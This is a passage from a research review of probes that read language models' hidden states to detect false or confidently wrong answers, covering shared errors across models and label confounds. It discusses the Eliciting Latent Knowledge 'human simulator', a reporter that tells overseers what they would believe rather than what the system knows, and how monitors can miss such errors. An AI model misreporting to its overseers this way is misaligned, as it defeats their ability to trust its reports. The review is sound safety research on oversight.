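Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for this resemblance inside Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, and had each model complete 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name. To measure this, they ran the model again while preventing later tokens from attending to the name, and compared the new next-token distribution *Q* with the original *P* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

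JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The divergence is 0 when blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. A wrong answer counts as an *associated hallucination* if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. Cheang and colleagues illustrate the associated kind with a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that texts often mention alongside him, instead of Honolulu. Llama-3-8B produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, so about one error in six depended heavily on the subject.

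Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier described factual recall in three stages. Early layers add stored information to the hidden states at the subject's name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn. The disruptions that changed the model's output for correct answers also changed it for associated hallucinations, but had much less effect on unassociated ones. The match in the attention stage partly follows from their method, as they acknowledge, because they had used attention to sort the errors. Their results for the other two stages are better evidence that the model recalls correct answers and associated hallucinations in the same way.

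The hidden states at the last token showed the same pattern. At layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. When little information about the person reaches the last token, the hidden states mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share, so they form a cluster that a probe can easily detect. Associated hallucinations instead overlap with correct answers.

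Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs:

| Score | Llama-3-8B, associated | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Answer token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
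| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

They trained a separate probe for each kind of hallucination, using 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, so a lack of training examples doesn't explain the low figures for associated hallucinations. Fine-tuning was also less effective on associated hallucinations. Llama-3-8B declined to answer 82% of new unassociated prompts after training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% of new associated prompts after training on 1,000 associated ones.

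Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. But the AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above chance, while the answer's probability does not help at all. The hidden states therefore contain some further information about correctness, though too little to rely on.

A probe's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly a third of the errors. A test set full of obscure people will overstate how well a probe works if it is mostly used to check answers about famous people.

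### Errors that survive resampling

Confident errors can also be defined by the model's behaviour alone. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes sampling less random than usual. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other. A wrong answer is a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples agree with it, and an *inconsistent error* if any sample differs. A model that says "Sydney" in 13 samples out of 20 would normally make an inconsistent error. The boundary is noisy, since an answer with a 90% chance on each draw would count as self-consistent only about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

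Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

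The number of self-consistent errors could stay the same even if the errors change, because a larger model could correct some old misconceptions while becoming consistently wrong on questions it used to answer inconsistently. Faulty reference answers could also keep the count from falling below a certain level, because a model that consistently gives the right answer to a mislabelled question appears to make a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues checked their automatic grading by hand and found one disagreement in 300 answers, but a check on grading would not necessarily reveal mistakes in the reference answers.

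They then tested four families of error detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of "true". The third is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers spread. The last is a probe, here a small neural network on the hidden state of the answer's last token. Averaged over the four models and two datasets, the AUROCs were:

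| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The collapse of semantic entropy as an error detector follows almost directly from how these errors were defined. Tan and colleagues selected them because the samples agreed, while the correct answers included some on which the samples differed. Semantic entropy therefore tends to be lower for the errors, which makes them look safer than the correct answers.

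A probe that read only how strongly the model favours an answer should also score about 0.5 or lower on self-consistent errors. The probes averaged 0.81 and 0.75, so they must have read something else too. This is some of the best evidence against the view that correctness probes read only answer mass. It also fits the earlier result that probes beat output confidence even on the half of items where each model was most confident.

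This result is weaker evidence that the probes read truth. The AUROC pools questions, so a probe could do well by recognising the kinds of question that tend to produce confident mistakes. A probe trained on trivia still worked on science questions, and vice versa, so it is less likely to rely on a cue specific to one dataset, but it could still rely on a more general cue.

The probes tested on self-consistent errors were also trained with no other kind of wrong answer, so learning to measure agreement among samples would not have helped them. An ordinary training set contains many inconsistent errors, which a probe can catch by reading the model's uncertainty. A probe trained on such a set may do worse on self-consistent errors than the table suggests.

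### Adding a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues suspected that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to expose these errors. They also noticed that different models tend to make different ones. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. So they ran each question and answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

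score = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂.

The score s₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer, and s₂ comes from the second model. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was chosen by testing different values on separate validation data. The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes much less compute than drawing many new samples from it.

On self-consistent errors, the combined score raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. AUROC on inconsistent errors also rose, to 0.94 and 0.92 respectively, so self-consistent errors remained harder to detect. A second model is unlikely to help much with errors that both models make.

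A closer look at Qwen2.5-7B shows where the improvement came from. On its self-consistent errors in SciQ, the probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Tan and colleagues tried four second models:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Combined score | Weight on second model (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
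| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the original model zero weight. Most of the gain from the large models therefore seems to come from having a more knowledgeable model read the answer, and very little from combining its reading with the original model's. Tan and colleagues don't compare their method with asking the large model whether the answer is right, which would show how much the second probe is needed.

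More surprisingly, hidden states from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which had no part in writing the answers, were almost as useful as those of Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote them. Much of what the original probe detected must therefore be available to any reasonably capable model that reads the question and answer. It can't depend heavily on private information about how Qwen2.5-7B arrived at its answer.

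### False beliefs and unused knowledge

A model can be confidently wrong because it has learned something false, or because it has learned the right answer and fails to use it. The difference affects what a probe can detect. If a model has learned that Australia's capital is Sydney, its computation may contain no sign that "Sydney" is a mistake. A probe could still learn from its labels that the model often goes wrong when a country's capital isn't its largest city, but that information about the model's weaknesses would come from the people who marked the answers.

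If the model has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra but says "Sydney" anyway, a probe has a better chance of detecting the error, because the model's hidden states may show some sign of the conflict. The probe can still fail, since it reads only hidden states and the model may not have retrieved the right answer from its weights.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model knows the answer but gives a wrong one. They asked Mistral, Llama and Gemma models each question six times and kept, for each model, the questions it got right every time. They then asked these questions again with a different introduction, such as one in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project, and some of the answers were now wrong. To see which of these errors were confident, they measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's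 first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the cut-off. These confident errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, using the first token's probability, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27% (errors in both sets as a percentage of all errors in either), while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made confidence less informative. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

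A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used a wider range of prompts, including instructions to be accurate. With one of these, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox". Under a new prompt, models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. On the thin definition of belief, these models believed different things under different prompts.

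Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models contained the right answers by intervening on their activations. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, then added a multiple of the difference to selected attention heads while the model answered. The intervention adds no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the model had always answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had got wrong all six times.

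That supports the division but doesn't show that it is exact. Most errors of both kinds remained after the intervention. Six failures also don't prove that a model holds a false belief, because it may be guessing, or it may know the answer but fail to produce it with the prompts tried. Gekhman and colleagues had already argued that some knowledge never appears in a model's answers.

Probes did fairly well at detecting errors the model made despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at the answer's last token to separate these errors from correct answers. A probe trained with one type of prompt was nearly as accurate with another, usually within 5 percentage points. The errors and the correct answers all came from questions that the model had first answered correctly six times out of six, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting questions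 the model knew nothing about.

They also compared ways of getting a model to withhold wrong answers, looking separately at confident errors. Methods based on output confidence did much worse on these than on errors in general, and methods based on special prompts did worst. The linear probe did only slightly worse on them. Raising the share of confident errors in its training data to 65% improved the probe further, and it then beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%, though it still missed many confident errors.

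There is direct evidence that probes can catch some confident errors when the model has the right answer available. There is much less evidence about false beliefs, which the first of these papers left for future work. Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations probably include many false beliefs, but their sorting method doesn't test whether the model could give the right answer under another prompt. A direct test would compare how probes perform on false beliefs and on errors where the model has the right answer available but doesn't give it, at the same level of output confidence.

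Larger models also sometimes fail to use what they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web access. In one test, a description fits two similar scientists except for a final fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet a model may still choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. When the models had to choose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues didn't use probes, so their results don't show whether hidden states would reveal these errors.

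### When a chain of reasoning goes wrong

On problems that need many steps, being able to reach the right answer is the counterpart of having it available. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard maths problems. They sampled 144,000 solutions, or *traces*, from each model and split them into steps of at least 400 tokens. For traces that ended in a wrong answer, they restarted the model from various points and let it finish 8 or 16 times from each point. The share of continuations that reach a correct answer estimates V(t), the chance of success after step *t*.

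They then defined the best reachable value at each step as the highest chance of success at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t.

This value can only stay level or fall as the trace goes on. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as unrecoverable once it is at or below 0.1, which gives three types of failure:

- **Capability gap:** the trace is unrecoverable before the model has written its first step.
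- **PIT** (the paper's label): the trace starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through.
- **Near miss:** the trace remains recoverable at every point tested but still ends in a wrong answer.

Their correctness probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of every step up to the current one and learned from the final answer's label. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 (4B) and 0.77 (8B) for a classifier that used only features of the text. It was also well calibrated overall. Yet it gave most wrong answers at least a 50% chance of being right:

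| Failure type | Share of Qwen3-8B's wrong traces | Scored as correct, Qwen3-4B | Scored as correct, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Base rates partly explain the high overall rates. About 83% of Qwen3-8B's traces were correct, so even a probe with no information would put every trace above 50%. The differences between the failure types are more informative. The probe was most likely to catch a near miss, where another attempt had a reasonable chance of success, and least likely to catch errors from which the model would rarely recover. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between PITs and near misses was still 12.5 percentage points after Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for the problem's difficulty, the best reachable value at the start, the trace's length and the position of the answer. For Qwen3-4B, the gap shrank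 to 3.7 points.

We would expect this pattern from a probe that partly reads how settled the model is on its answer. From the end of a PIT, the model almost never reaches the correct answer, while from the end of a near miss it still sometimes does. But a low chance of success doesn't show that the model is settled on one wrong answer, because its continuations could end in many different ones. Subhnil and colleagues would need to compare the continuations' final answers to show that the probe was responding to confidence.

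The *combined probe* read the same hidden states, but for incorrect traces it was trained to predict the share of successful continuations at each point instead of the final label. This reversed the order of the scores. For Qwen3-8B, the chance that a random PIT scored higher than a random near miss fell from 76% with the original probe to 40% with the combined probe. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 36%.

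The new target didn't make the probe better at finding errors. Its AUROC for separating correct traces from incorrect ones was about 0.025 lower for both models. The change in order is also close to what the probe was trained to produce, since by definition a near miss has a higher share of successful continuations at its last tested point than a PIT does. The labels can't explain the whole change, because the two probes also differed in their training schedule, in how they weighted the steps, and in whether they could use later steps when scoring an earlier one. The result does show that the same hidden states support opposite rankings of these failures, so a high score from one probe doesn't show which errors another probe could find in them.

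The original probe could hardly distinguish capability gaps, which suggest that a problem is beyond the model's reach, from PITs, which suggest that a solution went wrong along the way. A separate classifier did a little better. It used a transcoder, a fixed approximation of part of a layer that breaks the layer's activity into many sparse features. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without access to the model's internals.

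Finding the step at which a PIT becomes unrecoverable proved harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to do this for Qwen3-4B, and it came within two steps of the right place in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always picked the same fraction of the way through the trace. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, so the hidden states may contain some information about the location. The labels limit what can be learned from any probe, since they come from only 8 or 16 continuations at roughly every second step. For about half of the traces, the researchers also mistakenly read the final step's hidden state from a position in a previous step.

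## Do probes on different models share the same misconceptions?

Tan and colleagues caught more errors by adding a second model's hidden states, but this can help only where the second model does not make the same mistake. If both models have learned the same false claim, probes on both may classify it as true, and their agreement will look like evidence that the claim is correct.

A probe can acquire a misconception either from the language model, which learned it from its training text, or from the people who labeled the probe's training data.

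### Misconceptions in the training text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehood* and a test for such errors. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so training to predict text rewards the model for giving it. A wrong product of two large numbers is a different kind of error, which happens because the model has not learned its training distribution well enough. More training should reduce multiplication errors, but it could make imitative falsehoods more common.

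TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

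Lin and colleagues tested whether awkward wording explained the wrong answers, a particular concern because they had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to choose the questions, also did worse as they got larger. Lin and colleagues say that a falsehood GPT-3 had learned by imitation would probably carry over to GPT-J, because the two models were trained on similar text. These models are now very old, and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing size. But the argument about shared text applies to any two models that learn from the same web pages.

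Different models may share misconceptions in their hidden states as well as their answers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial sequences of two facts, each a subject followed by an attribute (as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British"). In most sequences both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random. When the first attribute is wrong, the second is random, so a model can predict it better by not relying on memorised facts. The models first memorised which attribute goes with which subject, and only later developed a linear separation between true and false sequences.

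In the simplest version, a single layer compares the attribute it has memorised for the subject with the one in the text. If the two match, their contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The normalisation step then turns this difference in length into one a linear probe can read. Real text also gives a model some reason to learn this. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were scattered at random (0.09% against 0.044%).

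In this setting, "true" means the attribute that most often follows the subject in training. The most frequent attribute was always correct because the errors in the artificial data were random, but misconceptions are not random. If most of a model's training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would mark "Canberra" as the mismatch, both in that model and in a second model trained on the same text. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this case, and large models may also compute truth in other ways.

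### Misconceptions in the labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the second route through a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the system's internal state. The reporter learns from situations that people can judge for themselves.

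Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the system has inferred about the room into an answer, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. They give identical answers on the training data as long as the labels are right. If the labels contain a systematic human mistake, only the human simulator reproduces it, so training favours that reporter.

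Labelling errors can favour a probe that tracks popular opinion over one that tracks truth. Suppose annotators label 1,000 training claims and wrongly mark 30 popular misconceptions as true. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would match 970 labels, while one that tracked popular opinion would match all 1,000. A test set labelled by the same annotators would also favour the second probe. Random labelling errors do less harm because they can't be predicted from the hidden states.

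A linear probe cannot reproduce a person's reasoning, but it may not need to. A language model learns from text people wrote, so its hidden states may already contain information about what people usually say on a subject.

Christiano and colleagues think label errors are easier to deal with than the ambiguity that remains even when every label is right. They suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples with an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data training needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. TruthfulQA's error rate is probably much higher. An outside checker disagreed with its reference answers on 7 of 100 questions, although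 Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the checker's mistakes.

Researchers can avoid most label errors by using only facts that nobody disputes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023), who introduced the mass-mean probe, therefore built datasets of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also took care to separate truth from likely wording. For statements about which country a city is in, the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely way to continue "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France". A probe that works on both sets can't be relying on the probability of the text alone. But Levinstein and Herrmann's argument implies that undisputed facts can't show whether a probe has learned truth or common belief.

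### How often two probes accept the same falsehood

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measures how often two models err on the same claims, using only false claims. For each claim, E₁ is 1 if the first probe accepts it as true and 0 if the probe rejects it, and E₂ records the same for the second probe. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the probes' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The *false agreement* rate, FA, is the share of false claims that both probes accept, which is the average of E₁E₂.

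The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated probes would have by chance. The second is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes.

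Take error rates of 10% and 5%. The product p₁p₂ is 0.005, and the square root is about 0.065. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first probe accepts 100 and the second accepts 50, and the correlation determines how many of these are the same:

| Correlation ρ | False claims both probes accept | Second probe's 50 errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.28 | 23 | 27 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 |

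The correlation here cannot exceed 0.69, because the two probes can share at most the second probe's 50 errors. At these error rates, false agreement can be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% even without negative correlation, so the accuracy of two probes does not show how well one checks the other.

### Results for 15 models

The study covered 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: Marks and Tegmark's statements, TruthfulQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one text follows from another) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive). The 15 models form 105 pairs. Two models had no IMDB data, which left 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

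For each model, the researchers compared a probe with the model's own output, meaning the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The outputs were strongly biased towards "Yes", and at their normal cut-off, two models' outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims. For a fairer comparison, the researchers raised each output's cut-off until it accepted the same share of claims as the probe. These are the averages, as percentages of false claims:

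| | Matched outputs | Mass-mean probes | Matched outputs | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap, p₁p₂ | 9.3 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| Overlap from correlated errors | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| False agreement | 13.3 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer errors, so fewer of them coincided by chance. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. The average correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the outputs, a gap small enough to be consistent with no difference. For logistic probes, the correlation was 0.12 higher than for the matched outputs, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.19. The overlap from correlated errors can fall slightly even as the correlation rises, because it also depends on the error rates.

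Reading hidden states instead of outputs therefore didn't make the models' mistakes more independent. Some of the correlation between logistic probes arises because both probes in a pair were trained on the same labelled examples. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.043 but did not change false agreement. The comparison also favours the probes on accuracy, because only the probes were trained on the labels.

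A second probe was a weak check on the first, because the two disagreed on only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe got wrong.

### Pairing models from different families

Taking the second model from a different developer, in the hope that it would make different mistakes, lowered the error correlation but made little difference to false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, while false agreement was 9.8% and 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.35, and false agreement was 8.4% and 8.9%.

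The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two probes each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated probes each accept 23% of false claims, the benefit disappears.

Differences in accuracy did affect the averages, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than most. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy. False agreement was then 8.4% both within and across families for logistic probes, but for mass-mean probes it was still higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%). That gap was no longer clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

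Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement ranging from about 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors did not always give the lowest false agreement. On Marks and Tegmark's statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its probes were less accurate. The researchers recommend measuring shared errors directly on data similar to what the models will judge, instead of relying on model family.

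### Why a consistency check misses some shared errors

Measuring false agreement requires labels, which are usually missing when people most need a check. Logic can partly replace them. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so a probe that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two probes accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can count it without knowing which claim is false. The fraction of contradictory pairs that both probes accept is called the *consistency floor* because false agreement can't be lower.

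A probe can reverse a pair of contradictory claims, accepting the false one and rejecting the true one. Suppose two probes both accept "Australia's capital is Sydney, not Canberra" and both reject "Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney". Each probe's verdicts are consistent, and the two probes agree. Two correct probes would give the same pattern of verdicts for a country whose capital is its largest city. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* proves that no bound based only on the verdicts can count these shared reversals, because swapping which claim is true turns an error into a correct answer without changing any verdict.

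The researchers' example has 100 pairs of claims. Both probes accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. False agreement is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%. The check can't distinguish the other 4 pairs from agreement on the truth.

How much the check catches depends heavily on how the probes were trained. On BoolQ, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement between mass-mean probes, while shared reversals accounted for 73%. These probes had trained on both claims of each pair, which taught them to give opposite answers. When they trained on only one claim from each pair, the floor accounted for 20%. For the models' outputs at their normal cut-off, it accounted for 74%, largely because models that say "Yes" to nearly everything often contradict themselves. Making a probe more consistent can therefore hide its errors from this check without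 removing them. A misconception that a model applies consistently would produce a reversal.

The researchers also trained a detector, with labels, to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Within a dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.82 for mass-mean probes. A detector that used only one of the two models did just as well, and ranking the same claims with the models' logistic truth probes did better, at 0.90. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of a large second model came from that model's own reading. On datasets it had not been trained on, the detector's average AUROC fell to about 0.65, and on TruthfulQA it was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

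### Are the shared errors misconceptions?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* counts shared errors but does not establish what caused them. The paper notes that they may reflect real misconceptions the models have in common, or just a common reaction to familiar-sounding text.

The datasets suggest that many of the shared errors are not misconceptions in the usual sense. In BoolQ, RTE and IMDB, whether a claim is true depends on a text in the prompt, so a shared error usually comes from misreading that text. Marks and Tegmark's statements are about the world, but they include claims that nobody believes, such as that fifty-one is larger than fifty-two. Yet mass-mean probes' errors were more correlated on those statements (0.36) than on TruthfulQA (0.19), the only dataset designed around false beliefs. Mistaken labels can make two accurate probes appear to err together,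 but they are unlikely to explain the correlation on Marks and Tegmark's statements, which contain almost none.

Probes also had their largest advantage over outputs on TruthfulQA. False agreement was 21.0% for the matched outputs and 10.2% for mass-mean probes, so the models' hidden states contained evidence against many popular falsehoods that the models accepted in their outputs. But these probes were trained on labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, so they may have learned to recognize typical misconceptions.

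When the researchers held out TruthfulQA and trained mass-mean probes on the other four datasets, 36% of the TruthfulQA claims that both probes accepted were false, the highest share for any held-out dataset. Misconceptions may explain this, but so may the change in format from statements and long passages to questions with answers. Comparing popular falsehoods with equally plausible but unpopular ones on the same topics would help separate these explanations.

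### Beliefs from past eras

Sturgeon and colleagues, whose role-playing models appeared earlier, made a similar comparison. For each of 15 historical characters, they had a language model write 120 *era-believed* statements, false claims that the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected 120 *era-false* statements on similar topics, which are also false but which the character would have rejected. If a truth probe responds to how widely people have believed something, it should score the era-believed statements higher.

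Sturgeon and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B without any role-play. The average score was +0.41 for statements that were accepted at the time and are still true, −1.10 for era-believed falsehoods and −0.97 for era-false ones, so falsehoods that were once believed did not score higher on average than the era-false statements.

A separate linear probe, trained to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, was 95.2% accurate, so the hidden states did contain the distinction. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The probe may have succeeded partly by detecting the kind of statement, because the instructions asked for superseded theories in the era-believed group and some invented historical events in the era-false group. Even so, the result makes the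 human simulator a more realistic worry for simple probes. If information about what a certain group of people would accept can be read linearly, a probe could learn to use it when the labels reward that.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B in a system prompt to role-play one of the characters also raised the truth probe's scores for era-believed statements relative to era-false ones. This happened for all 15 characters, but era-believed statements still scored much closer to other falsehoods than to truths. Some of this effect came from historical context in general. In a related test that put biographical facts in the prompt instead, facts about the wrong characters had about three quarters of the effect of facts about the right one.

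This is good evidence that a truth probe can separate truth from what people used to believe, but much weaker evidence that it can separate truth from what people believe now. Modern text describes the aether as a discarded theory, so a model that had only learned today's consensus would also give these statements low scores. The harder cases are falsehoods that most people and most of the training text still repeat.

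## Can familiarity, length or wording explain a probe's success?

A probe may also succeed by detecting something simpler than truth or common belief. Language models answer questions about famous people correctly more often than questions about obscure ones, and their wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. A probe trained on correctness labels can therefore predict them from either the person's fame or the answer's length.

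Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions about famous people right, but only 100 of 500 questions about obscure people. A probe that detected only fame would give every answer about a famous person the same high score and every answer about an obscure person the same low score. There are 250,000 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer would score higher in 400 × 400 = 160,000 of these pairs, lower in 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the same in the other 80,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC would be 0.80. Within either group, it would be 0.5, because all the answers would have the same score.

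Researchers can test for a confound by holding it fixed, for example by scoring the probe only on examples about famous people. They can also predict correctness from the confound alone and measure how much better the probe does.

### Familiarity

Two studies from July 2026 measured how clearly a model's activations show whether it recognises a name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model had to say in one sentence who or what a name referred to. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that looked Polish in each category.

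A linear probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model and group. Two measures that need no labels did almost as well. They describe how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its neurons. If neuron *i* has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ².

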